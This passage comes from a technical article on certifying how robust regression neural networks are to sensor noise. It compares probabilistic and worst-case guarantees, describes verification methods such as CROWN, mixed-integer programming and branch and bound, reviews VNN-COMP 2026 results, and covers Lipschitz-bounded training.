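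With a tolerance of 4σ, this network has an ℓ2 radius r of 4σ. Nearly every noise vector is more than three times as long as r, so anyone who required r to exceed the length of the noise would reject the network. Yet the noise pushes the output outside the tolerance in only about 1 reading in 16,000.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the gap depends on how sensitivity is spread across the inputs. If the output depends on only one input, the ℓ∞ radius is 4σ, and about 1.4% of noise vectors fall outside the ℓ∞ box of that radius. If the output is equally sensitive to every input, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 14.7 and the ℓ∞ radius is only 0.27σ, which is smaller than most individual errors.

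A nonlinear network doesn't always benefit from this cancellation. The distance from the reference input, ‖x − x₀‖₂, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but noise in 216 inputs moves it by about 14.7σ every time. A ReLU network can approximate this function closely. What does carry over is a standard theorem about the spread of the output under Gaussian noise. If L is the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, the chance that the output is more than t away from its average under the noise is at most

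2·exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs. For L = 1 and t = 5σ, it is below 0.00001. The average output may be far from f(x₀), as it is for the distance function, so an engineer would have to estimate that difference separately.

### Should a system accept a small risk?

Researchers disagree about whether a worst-case guarantee is the right goal for random noise. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that such a guarantee is often unnecessary in benign environments, where keeping the probability of failure below an acceptable level is enough. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2021) note that an international guide on safety standards sets the goal of tolerable risk because absolute safety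 is unattainable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to training by requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all, which eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Whether a risk is small depends on how often the system runs. Zhao distinguishes systems that operate continuously, where the usual measure is failures per unit of time, from systems that respond to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For g, even a failure probability of 0.006% means about 2.3 violations per hour at ten readings per second. That rate may be harmless if the system averages many readings, but unacceptable if one bad output triggers an action.

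A probability also doesn't measure the size of a violation, which matters in regression. Zhao lists conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, as one alternative. For g with σ = 0.1, the average output change in the worst 1% of readings is about 0.145, within the tolerance of 0.2.

The main objection to probabilistic guarantees is that engineers rarely know the noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that it is often infeasible to justify a particular distribution for each application, so they search for the distribution within a given perturbation limit that makes a classifier fail most often. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions and try versions in which the noise can depend on the image, its true class or both.

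The table shows results for one image classifier, ResNet18, on small colour images. The first two rows give the average share of perturbed copies that keep the correct class, and the last gives the share of images still classified correctly under attack. Every row counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The perturbation limits are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

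| Perturbation | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Worst distribution found | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Gradient attack | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

The assumed distribution matters. At the largest limit, failures are about 13 times as common under the worst distribution found as under uniform noise. That distribution came from a search, so a worse one may exist. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the true minimum, but their estimate of it rose from 73% to 84%, so the search must have missed worse distributions.

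If the noise can follow any distribution within the size limit, the minimum robustness over those distributions equals worst-case robustness, because a distribution can put all its probability on the worst perturbation. An engineer who knows only the largest size of the noise therefore needs the worst-case radius. Probabilistic guarantees become useful when there is evidence of some further property of the noise, such as independence between sensors.

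### Combining proofs with a noise model

One way to certify a failure probability is to start from a worst-case proof. *PROVEN* (2018) uses existing verifiers to bound the output between two linear functions throughout the ball. It then calculates how likely these functions are to cross the limit, assuming Gaussian noise or independent bounded errors. This takes almost no computation beyond the worst-case bounds. For g, both linear functions would be 0.5x₂ as long as both neurons stay active, so the bounds are exact.

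Any looseness in the linear bounds carries over to the method's certificates, and the bounds get looser as the network gets deeper or the ball gets larger. In tests by Anderson and Sojoudi on a small digit classifier, *PROVEN* could not certify a radius of 0.05 on average, even when allowed a failure probability of 0.1%. The exact worst-case radius was about 0.07, so the probabilistic certificate was weaker than an exact worst-case one.

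Mangal and colleagues apply a similar idea to Lipschitz constants, because most trained networks do not have a low global constant. They require the output to change by at most k times the input distance for most pairs of nearby inputs. To model how likely each input is, they use a second neural network that generates inputs from random numbers. They divide the space of random numbers into boxes and bound the Lipschitz constant over the inputs that each box can produce. They then count the probability of every box with a bound of at most k towards the guarantee.

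### Certifying with random samples

Anderson and Sojoudi avoid worst-case bounds altogether. Their method leaves the network unchanged, unlike the smoothing that Zhang and Frank use, which adds noise on purpose. For a regression network with one output, the simplest version works like this:

1. Choose the acceptable failure probability q, and the acceptable chance β that the certificate is wrong.
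2. Draw N independent samples of the noise and run the network on each perturbed input.
3. For each output, calculate the remaining margin, δ − |f(x) − f(x₀)|.
4. If the smallest margin is not negative, the output stays within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − q.

The general version fits a set around the sampled outputs, choosing the set that stays as far as possible from the unsafe region. If the fitting problem is convex, a sufficient number of samples is

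N ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/β) + p),

where p is the number of parameters that describe the set. With q = 0.001, β = 0.00001 and p = 1, this gives 25,026 samples. The number of inputs and the size of the network do not appear in the formula.

A simple pass-or-fail test needs fewer samples. If the true failure probability were above q, the probability that all N samples pass would be below (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this bound equal to β and solving for N gives about 11,508 samples.

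Anderson and Sojoudi tested the sampling method on digit classifiers with 784 inputs and uniform noise in an ℓ∞ box. For ten images, they checked the margin between the correct class and one randomly chosen incorrect class. The exact worst-case radius averaged about 0.07 for two small networks, which had two and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. When a failure probability of 0.1% was allowed, the sampling method certified both networks, on average, against noise of 0.1. For the two-layer network, all ten images passed at 0.1, but only two did at 0.5.

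The difference was larger for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Sampling took about two seconds and certified noise of 0.5 on average, about 20 times the radius of 0.024 from a worst-case method. Some of this factor comes from looseness in the worst-case method, but how much is unclear because the exact radius of the larger network is unknown. The comparison with exact radii on the small networks is better evidence that worst-case guarantees are stricter than random noise requires.

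Sampling is less suited to very low failure probabilities. In the Gaussian example, g has a true failure probability of about 0.006%, far below a limit of 0.1%, but 11,508 samples contain at least one failure about half the time, and the simple test then does not certify the network. A test that allows a few failures would avoid this but needs more samples. The local Lipschitz certificate guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.013% without sampling. With two inputs, the worst-case approach is therefore better even for random noise.

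### Measuring how noise affects the average error

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the loss of accuracy instead of the chance of leaving a tolerance. They add Gaussian noise to every test input, with a standard deviation σ times that of the input variable, and calculate the mean squared error against the true values. They repeat this many times with new noise and use the 95th percentile of the mean squared errors as their robustness measure. Like the sampling method, this treats the network as a black box.

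Two of the five data sets involve regression, each with 31 points and a single input. In one, a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons predicts US cancer deaths per 100,000 people from the calendar year. The other covers flu vaccination rates. The measure reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.055 for cancer deaths and σ = 0.073 for vaccination. For the years 1990 to 2020, 0.055 standard deviations is about six months.

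These experiments demonstrate the method but show little about real sensors, because they assume Gaussian errors in the calendar year, which has no such errors in practice. Levene and Harris tested both regression networks on their training data because the data sets were so small, and they describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

Their overall ranking can also mislead. To compare data sets, they fit an S-shaped curve to the growth of the error and rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1. The cancer network's error doubles at the lowest noise level, but it eventually grows so large that this early increase looks small after rescaling, and the network ranks as the most robust of the five. The noise level at which the error doubles is more useful to an engineer.

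If the mean squared error on a test set is m, the share of test inputs with an error above a tolerance δ is at most m/δ². For cancer deaths, the noise-free mean squared error is 10.2, and doubling it gives 20.4. At that level, at most about 20% of the test points can have an error above 10 deaths per 100,000. This bound is much weaker than a robustness radius at each point, and it covers only the tested points and the noise used in the test.

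### Which errors break which guarantee

A worst-case certificate depends only on the size of the input error, while a probabilistic one also depends on the noise model:

| Change in the input errors | Worst-case certificate of radius η | Probabilistic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between sensors | Holds while errors stay within η | Fails if the model assumes independence |
| Constant bias | Holds if bias plus noise stays within η | Fails if the model omits the bias |
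| Drift | Holds until the total error exceeds η | May fail once the noise differs from the model |
| Sensor failure | Fails if the error exceeds η | Fails if the model omits such failures |
| Deliberate attack | Holds only within η | Fails |

Even a weak correlation between input errors can greatly increase the output error. In the linear network with 216 equally important inputs of the same sign, a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of errors raises the variance of the output from σ² to (1 + 215 × 0.1)σ² = 22.5σ², so its standard deviation is 4.7σ. The chance of exceeding a tolerance of 4σ grows from 0.006% to about 40%. A shared power supply or a change in temperature could cause such a correlation. If the gradient has entries of opposite sign, shared errors may instead cancel.

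Sampling can capture correlation between sensors if each sample records all their errors at the same moment. Correlation over time is harder because Anderson and Sojoudi assume independent samples. If an error persists for 100 readings, 25,026 consecutive readings contain only about 250 independent samples, roughly enough to certify a failure probability of 10% instead of 0.1%. The noise in operation must also have the same distribution as the noise in the test, although a modified version of the method allows a finite list of possible distributions.

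A spare margin helps when a sensor is biased. If the second sensor of g always reads 0.2 too high and also has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the chance of leaving the tolerance rises from 0.006% to about 2.3%. If the noise instead never exceeds 0.15 in magnitude, the total error is at most 0.35, which is within the certified radius of 0.4.

The same calculation can set a maintenance interval. With noise of up to 0.15 and a certified radius of 0.4, a sensor can drift by up to 0.25. If it drifts by at most 0.01 per month, the certificate at this input remains sufficient for 25 months after calibration. This calculation puts to practical use the interface between sensors and network that Cheng and colleagues proposed.

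Sensor failures usually cause input errors larger than any useful radius. Suppose the second sensor of g is stuck at 0 while the true input is (1, 1). The network outputs 0 instead of 0.5, an error of two and a half times the tolerance. The certificate at the reading (1, 0) is still correct, but the true input is far outside the certified ball. Detecting the fault requires another method, such as a comparison with other sensors, but several sensors may fail together. A test plan from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers systems for detecting simultaneous faults in an aircraft's angle-of-attack, total-pressure, static-pressure and altitude sensors.

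An attacker can choose the rare perturbations on which a probabilistic guarantee permits failure. Brau and colleagues note that such perturbations take relatively little computation to find, even though small ones seldom occur by chance. A worst-case certificate covers them up to its radius, but an attacker is not limited to perturbations the size of sensor noise. Somebody who controls a sensor accurate to ±0.15 can make it output a value that is wrong by 10, so a system exposed to attacks needs a radius based on what the attacker can change.

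## How formal verification computes the radius, and what lets it scale

An engineer who knows the required radius η still has to show that the network's robustness radius is at least η. If the radius certified by a Lipschitz bound is smaller than η, a formal verifier may still succeed, because it follows the whole ball of perturbed inputs through the layers. This takes more computation but can certify a larger radius, and sometimes the exact one.

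### A tolerance as two inequalities per output

For each output, the verifier has to prove two inequalities for every x in the ball:

f(x₀) + δ − f(x) ≥ 0  
f(x) − f(x₀) + δ ≥ 0

The value f(x₀) is a constant, obtained by running the network once. Both left-hand sides can therefore be added to the network as one more linear layer, and the verifier has to show that neither can become negative. A regression network with m outputs needs 2m inequalities. A classifier with k categories needs k − 1, one for each rival category, so a regression network with one output needs two inequalities, compared with nine for a classifier of ten digits.

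Some requirements need extra layers in the network. Ladner and colleagues describe two examples from VNN-COMP 2026. In the first, the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller has to stay close to a linear function of its inputs. The competition's file format could not express this requirement, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. In the second, a regression network predicts how to run a power grid, and the tolerance applies to violations of physical constraints such as the limits of a transmission line. The designers of that benchmark appended a component that computes the violations.

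### Interval bounds

The simplest verification method computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. For the example network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), with reference input (1, 0) and the ℓ∞ norm, it works like this:

1. The input x₁ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x₂ lies between −ε and ε.
2. The number entering P lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, and the number entering Q between 1 − 1.5ε and 1 + 1.5ε. If ε is at most 0.5, neither can be negative, so ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged.
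3. The output P − Q is at most (1 + 2ε) − (1 − 1.5ε) = 3.5ε. In the same way, it is at least −3.5ε.

The certified radius is 0.057, the ε at which the bound 3.5ε reaches the tolerance of 0.2. The true radius is 0.4, much larger, because step 3 combines the largest P with the smallest Q even though P is largest when both inputs rise and Q is smallest when both fall. The product of layer norms has the same weakness and certifies 0.05. Interval bounds are still useful because they take only about as much computation as two runs of the network, and the more accurate methods need ranges like those in step 2 as a starting point.

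### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Its best-known version is CROWN. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through the calculation on a small network. The steps are:

1. For each neuron, find a range from l to u for the number t that enters it, for example with interval bounds.
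2. If the neuron is stable, replace its output with t or with 0, which is exact. If it is unstable, its output lies below the line u(t − l)/(u − l) and above the line αt, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Start from the output and replace each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound, use the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
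4. The result is a linear function a·x + c that is never below the network's output in the ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, its largest value there is a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖₁. Swapping the lines in step 3 gives a lower bound.

In g, both neurons are stable up to ε = 0.5, so the replacement is exact. In step 3 the x₁ terms cancel, leaving (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 0.5x₂. The output therefore changes by at most 0.5ε, which certifies the true radius of 0.4.

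The network in Marzari and colleagues' example has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. The inputs can move by 2 from (0, 1), where the output is 6. Three of the four neurons are unstable, so the relaxation is no longer exact. With α = 0 for every neuron, the methods give these ranges:

| Method | Smallest output | Largest output | Bound on the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −56 | 32 | 62 |
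| Linear relaxation | −42 | 24.3 | 48 |
| Exact | −33 | 18.9 | 39 |

The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. For g with ε = 0.6, the input to P lies between −0.2 and 2.2, so P is unstable while Q is still active. The lower bound on g is −1.9 with α = 0 and −0.3, which is exact, with α = 1. An extension of the method, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time.

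Narrower ranges in step 1 also make the lines fit more closely. Marzari and colleagues estimated these ranges from random samples and certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. Because the samples can miss part of a neuron's range, their certificates hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

### A binary variable for each unstable neuron

Mixed-integer programming, which LipMIP uses to maximise the gradient, can also bound the output without any relaxation error. For an unstable neuron with input t between l and u, output z and a variable a that must be 0 or 1, four constraints describe ReLU exactly:

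z ≥ 0  
z ≥ t  
z ≤ u·a  
z ≤ t − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal t. If a = 0, the first and third force z to equal 0. The solver maximises and minimises the output over the ball. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, so for g the problem is an ordinary linear program up to ε = 0.5. Solving it confirms D(ε) = 0.5ε. At ε = 0.6 the problem has one binary variable, for P.

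If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the third and fourth constraints together reduce to z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the linear relaxation. Solvers start from this relaxed problem, so tight bounds l and u save time here too. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses the fast relaxation first and divides the problem only if it has to:

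1. Bound the output over the whole ball. If the bound is within the tolerance, the proof is finished.
2. Run an attack. If it finds a violating input, return that input.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive. Repeat the steps for each.

The verifier can cut the input box in two instead of splitting on a neuron. This works well with five inputs but poorly with hundreds, because each cut narrows the range of only one input.

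Suppose the tolerance for g is 0.35 and the verifier must check whether the radius is at least 0.6. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the output, which exceeds the tolerance, so the verifier splits on P. If P is active, g = 0.5x₂, which stays between −0.3 and 0.3. If P is inactive, g = −(x₁ + 0.5x₂), which could be as low as −1.9 over the whole box, so the split doesn't seem to have helped.

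But the second subproblem contains only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. For these inputs, adding β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 cannot increase the output, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on g. With β = 1 the expression becomes 0.5x₂, which is at least −0.3. The upper bound in this subproblem is −0.1, so both subproblems meet the tolerance and the proof is complete. β-CROWN is based on this use of the split, and the verifier α,β-CROWN is named after it and the search for α.

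Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that the program can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It can also return certified bounds on the output instead of a yes-or-no answer. This suits regression, because the same bounds can be checked against several tolerances.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then the relaxation, with no splitting. On a set of collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139. On a set of image classifiers with a short time limit, it proved 21, and the best tools proved only 25. The relaxation alone is therefore worth trying first.

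### Bisection between a proof and a violation

A verifier answers one query at a time, for one ball. To find the radius, an engineer can search between two bounds:

1. Take a certified radius as the lower bound. It can come from a Lipschitz constant or a linear relaxation.
2. Run an attack, and take the distance to the nearest violating input it finds as the upper bound.
3. Query the ball halfway between the bounds. A proof raises the lower bound to that size. A violating input lowers the upper bound to its distance from x₀, which may be less than the size of the ball.
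4. Stop when the gap is no larger than the required precision.

The tolerance for g is again 0.2. The product of layer norms gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the radius. An attack that follows the gradient from (1, 0) reaches (1, 0.5), where the output is 0.25, so the upper bound is 0.5. The verifier then proves robustness at 0.275 and 0.3875 and finds a violation at about 0.444. After these three queries, the radius is known to lie between 0.3875 and about 0.444.

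Each query that doesn't time out at least halves the gap. If the gap is w and the required precision is p, the search needs at most log₂(w/p) such queries, rounded up. A gap of 0.45 and a precision of 0.001 require nine queries. Raising the first lower bound from 0.05 to 0.3 saves only one, so there is little reason to spend much time on the starting bounds.

A timeout gives no result for the ball being checked, so both bounds stay the same. In Elsaleh and colleagues' version, the program then changes the direction and step size of its search, because a smaller ball may allow a proof and a larger one may contain a violation that is easier to find. If the search runs out of time, the lower bound is still a certified radius. Suppose the largest radius proved so far is 0.2, the nearest known violation is at 0.5, and every check between them has timed out. An application that needs a radius of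 0.15 can use the network, one that needs 0.6 cannot, and for 0.3 the answer is unknown.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues run several queries in parallel and cancel any that a result makes unnecessary. For example, a proof of robustness at radius 0.3 also settles a query at 0.2. Running three queries at a time cuts the remaining range to a quarter in each round, so a range of 1,000 steps takes five rounds instead of the ten needed with one query at a time. One slow query also doesn't delay the whole search. Even so, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to locate the radii precisely for some classifiers of small photographs and traffic signs.

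### Minimising the distance directly

A solver can also look for the nearest violating input in a single optimisation. It keeps the same mixed-integer constraints and minimises ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) ≥ f(x₀) + δ. A second program covers outputs that are too low, and the smaller of the two distances is the radius. *LEVIS* uses this approach to find the largest ball without violations around a given input. For g, the upper program reduces to minimising |x₂| subject to 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.2, which gives 0.4.

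The direct problem needs neuron ranges that are valid wherever the nearest violation could be. If an attack has found a violation of g at a distance of 0.5, the solver can use the ranges for the ball of that radius, in which both neurons are stable. If the nearest known violation is at a distance of 1, both neurons are unstable and the problem has two binary variables. Bisection can use smaller balls with narrower ranges, but it has to solve more problems. If the solver stops early on the direct problem, it usually still returns a lower bound on the distance, which gives a certified radius, as bisection does.

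Bosman and colleagues chose bisection because it works with any verifier, including future ones, whereas direct minimisation needs a program written for the purpose. They mention two such programs, MIPVerify and MarabouOpt, and note that MarabouOpt solves more problems on some benchmarks.

*LEVIS* also offers a faster version. It writes each neuron's input as p − q and its output as p, where p and q are nonnegative and at least one is zero. A nonlinear solver can handle this without binary variables, but it may stop at a violation that is not the nearest. *LEVIS* therefore solves the problem again with binary variables for those neurons where p and q are both zero. In tests, this was up to six times faster and came within 0.004 of the true optimum. The result is guaranteed to be optimal only if the other neurons keep their states throughout the ball. If they don't, the program can miss a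 closer violation and report a radius that is too large, so a safety case would need an ordinary verification query to confirm the radius.

### Three ways to save computation

Small balls reduce the computation most, because they leave most neurons stable. How small a ball has to be depends on the number of inputs that can change. If a neuron in the first layer has 800 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, an ℓ∞ perturbation of ε can move its pre-activation by up to 40ε. If the pre-activation is 1 at the centre of the ball, the neuron becomes unstable at ε = 0.025. If only ten of the inputs can change, it stays active up to ε = 2.

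The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons without changing its output at any input. The radius therefore stays the same, but the same property is harder to prove, and a verifier may need much longer on the rewritten network.

Another way to reduce computation is to check only the required radius. For g with a tolerance of 0.2 and sensors accurate to ±0.15, a single relaxation is enough. Such a query tends to take longest when the queried radius η is just below the true radius, because the bounds then have to be almost exact. The query also doesn't measure the spare margin, so the engineer has to run a second one at 0.25 to find out whether a sensor can drift by another 0.1.

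A verifier can also reuse much of its work across queries for the same input. When it proves that some combination of neuron states cannot lead to a violation, it can store that combination as a conflict. The conflict remains valid in a smaller ball, which contains no new inputs, but may fail in a larger one. In g, for example, no input within 0.9 of (1, 0) makes P active while Q is inactive. This is also true within 0.5, but not within 1.1.

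Elsaleh and colleagues built this into the verifier Marabou in March 2026. Before each query, their program loads the conflicts from every earlier query on a larger ball. If a query finds a violation, the next ball is smaller, so the program can reuse all the conflicts from that query. If a query ends in a proof, the next ball is larger, and only conflicts from balls larger than the new one are valid.

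In a test on 1,000 digit images, reuse lowered the average solving time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number solved within the time limit from 160 to 185, though most images remained unsolved. On average, the program recorded 107 conflicts per image but used them to rule out a subproblem or fix a neuron's state only about eight times.

The gain was larger for networks used to assess the stability of a spacecraft docking controller. These networks have a numerical output, like a regression network, and the state of the spacecraft has only four dimensions. Elsaleh and colleagues split the input box whenever a query timed out. Each part lies inside the original box, so all conflicts found earlier still applied. The average time for 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

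### Verifying a few physical parameters

In some systems, one physical cause moves many inputs at once. Suppose a temperature change of t shifts x₁ in the example by t and x₂ by 0.2t. The output of g then changes by at most 0.1|t|, so temperature errors of up to 2 keep the output within a tolerance of 0.2. The smallest ℓ∞ ball around (1, 0) that contains all these inputs has a radius of 2. In that ball, the output can change by 1, five times the tolerance. A verifier given only this ball would reject a system that is safe under the temperature errors that actually occur.

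Camera movement is a more extreme example, because a small turn changes thousands of pixels. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify image classifiers against it. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, from different camera positions. For a turn of the camera, the method works as follows:

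1. Write the value of each pixel as a function of the angle. The homography shows which point of the original image moves to that pixel, and interpolation between neighbouring pixels gives its value.
2. Calculate the pixel's value at several angles, and fit straight lines just above and just below the results. Between the sampled angles, the true curve may still cross the lines.
3. Use a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the curve can cross a line. If the amounts at the two ends of an interval of width w are J₁ and J₂, the amount anywhere inside is at most (J₁ + J₂)/2 + L·w/2. If this limit is too loose, cut the interval in two and repeat.
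4. Shift each line by the limit found in step 3. The lines now enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the range.
5. Give the lines for all pixels to a verifier, which treats the angle as the unknown.

The Lipschitz constant here bounds how fast the pixel's value changes with the angle, not how fast the network's output changes. Durand and colleagues obtain it from a formula for the derivative. The search in step 3 is fast because it varies only one quantity, the angle. With six independent position and rotation errors, it would have to divide a six-dimensional box into pieces, and their number could grow exponentially.

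For rotations of up to 5° in the image plane, computing the lines took 7 seconds per image on handwritten digits, compared with 88 seconds for the method on which Durand and colleagues built theirs. On small colour photographs, it took 99 seconds instead of 910. The share of digit images that they could certify fell quickly as the range of sideways turns (yaw) grew:

| Yaw of up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
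|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues certified no traffic-sign images for any of six kinds of camera movement. They attribute this to fragile networks, but 178 of the queries timed out, so some of those images may be robust. They also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible. It passed for 16% of images when the camera could move by 10 cm, and for 1% when the camera could turn by 1°.

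All these networks are classifiers, but steps 1 to 4 do not depend on what the network predicts. An engineer could use the same lines with the two tolerance inequalities for a network that estimates the distance to a runway. The robustness radius would then be an angle in degrees, which is easier to compare with the specification of a camera mount than a change in pixel values is. The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view. For movements other than a pure turn, the scene must also be flat.

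### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These totals mix very different problems, so it is better to look at networks with numerical outputs separately. In the table, "solved" means that the best tool found either a proof or a violation:

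| Networks | Output | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft components | Number | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generator with a distance estimate | Number | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | Numbers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Choice of turn | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
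| Digits, house numbers and photographs | Category | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | Category | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

When researchers first studied these properties of the collision-avoidance networks, some queries took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The aircraft-component networks are the closest to the regression networks in this field. Seven tools solved every query, including one that ran without a graphics processor. But the queries are easier than the number of inputs suggests. The robustness queries let only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs change, by 5% to 40%. Real sensor noise would affect all the inputs at once, probably by smaller amounts, and these results do not show that a verifier could handle that.

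The image generator has up to 68 million parameters, yet the best tools solved all but one of its queries. Five numbers, including the requested distance, control the picture, and the network then estimates the distance from it. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the input box finely. Of the 20 solved queries, 12 ended in a violation, which is often faster to find than a proof. The result shows that a large network can be tractable if few inputs vary, but not that a network of the same size with hundreds of noisy sensors would be.

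Evidence on verification under many simultaneous perturbations comes mainly from classifiers. The 100-category benchmark excludes images whose robustness a basic relaxation could already prove, so the best tool scored its 80% on harder cases. On six networks trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 queries unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

Giving the verifier more time may not help much. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, gave each query five minutes because the number of solved queries had levelled off by then in the previous year's competition. They trained ten copies of one digit classifier that differed only in the random seed used in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. At a perturbation size of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3% of the test images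 on average, but the standard deviation between copies was 28.9 points.

These shares count timeouts as failures, so they reflect both how robust each copy was and how hard it was to verify. A network's size is a poor predictor of what a verifier can prove about it. A proof covers only one set of weights, and retraining the same network on the same data can change the result considerably.

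## Building models whose radius is easier to prove

A verifier takes the trained network as it is, but an engineer who can still change the model has two other options. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a slope limit built into every layer, while randomised smoothing averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these as the best-performing approaches for certifying classifiers against ℓ2 perturbations. Both also work for regression, but the drawbacks are different.

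### Limiting the slope of every layer

If every weight matrix has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1 and the activation function never has a slope above 1, the product of the layer norms is at most 1, and so is the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the output by L then gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

Certifying a classifier takes one run of the network per input, because the radius depends on the margin at that input. A regression network with a fixed tolerance δ and Lipschitz constant L has a certified radius of δ/L at every input. An engineer therefore knows the radius as soon as L is fixed, without running the network.

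Spectral normalisation imposes the limit by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This has to happen during training, so that the weights can adapt to the limit. Normalising only after training leaves the certified radius unchanged. In the example network g, the layer norms are 1.78 and 1.41, so normalisation divides the output by 2.52 and lowers the Lipschitz bound to 1. The tolerance of 0.2 has to shrink by the same factor, to 0.079, so the certified ℓ2 radius is still 0.079. The bound is also as loose as before, since the normalised network's true constant is only 0.56.

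Orthogonal matrices make the product bound tighter. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it has no direction of greatest stretch that the next layer could fail to share. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls the weights towards orthogonality. They only get close to it, so the limit is not strict.
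- The software trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix, this is a rotation, and training chooses the angle.
- The training algorithm itself moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so the algorithm multiplies the weights by a small rotation instead.

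*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the rotation method. Computing the rotations exactly takes too long for large matrices, but each training step is small, so a few terms of a power series are usually accurate enough. The small errors add up, so once per pass through the training data the program removes them by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The largest LipNeXt models have one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million.

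This approach does not cover transformers with standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The validity of a certificate also depends on the software that computes L. The usual method for finding the largest singular value, power iteration, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. For the first layer of g, starting from the direction (1, 0), it gives 1.4142 and then 1.7804, but the exact value is 1.7808. Brau and colleagues recommend a method that approaches the value from above. They also describe bugs in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier reported that a network was robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks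 found more violations than that figure allows.

### Why sorting can replace ReLU

ReLU makes it hard to use the full slope that the limit allows. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each layer then has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2 and the certified radius is half the true one.

GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of numbers in descending order, avoids this loss:

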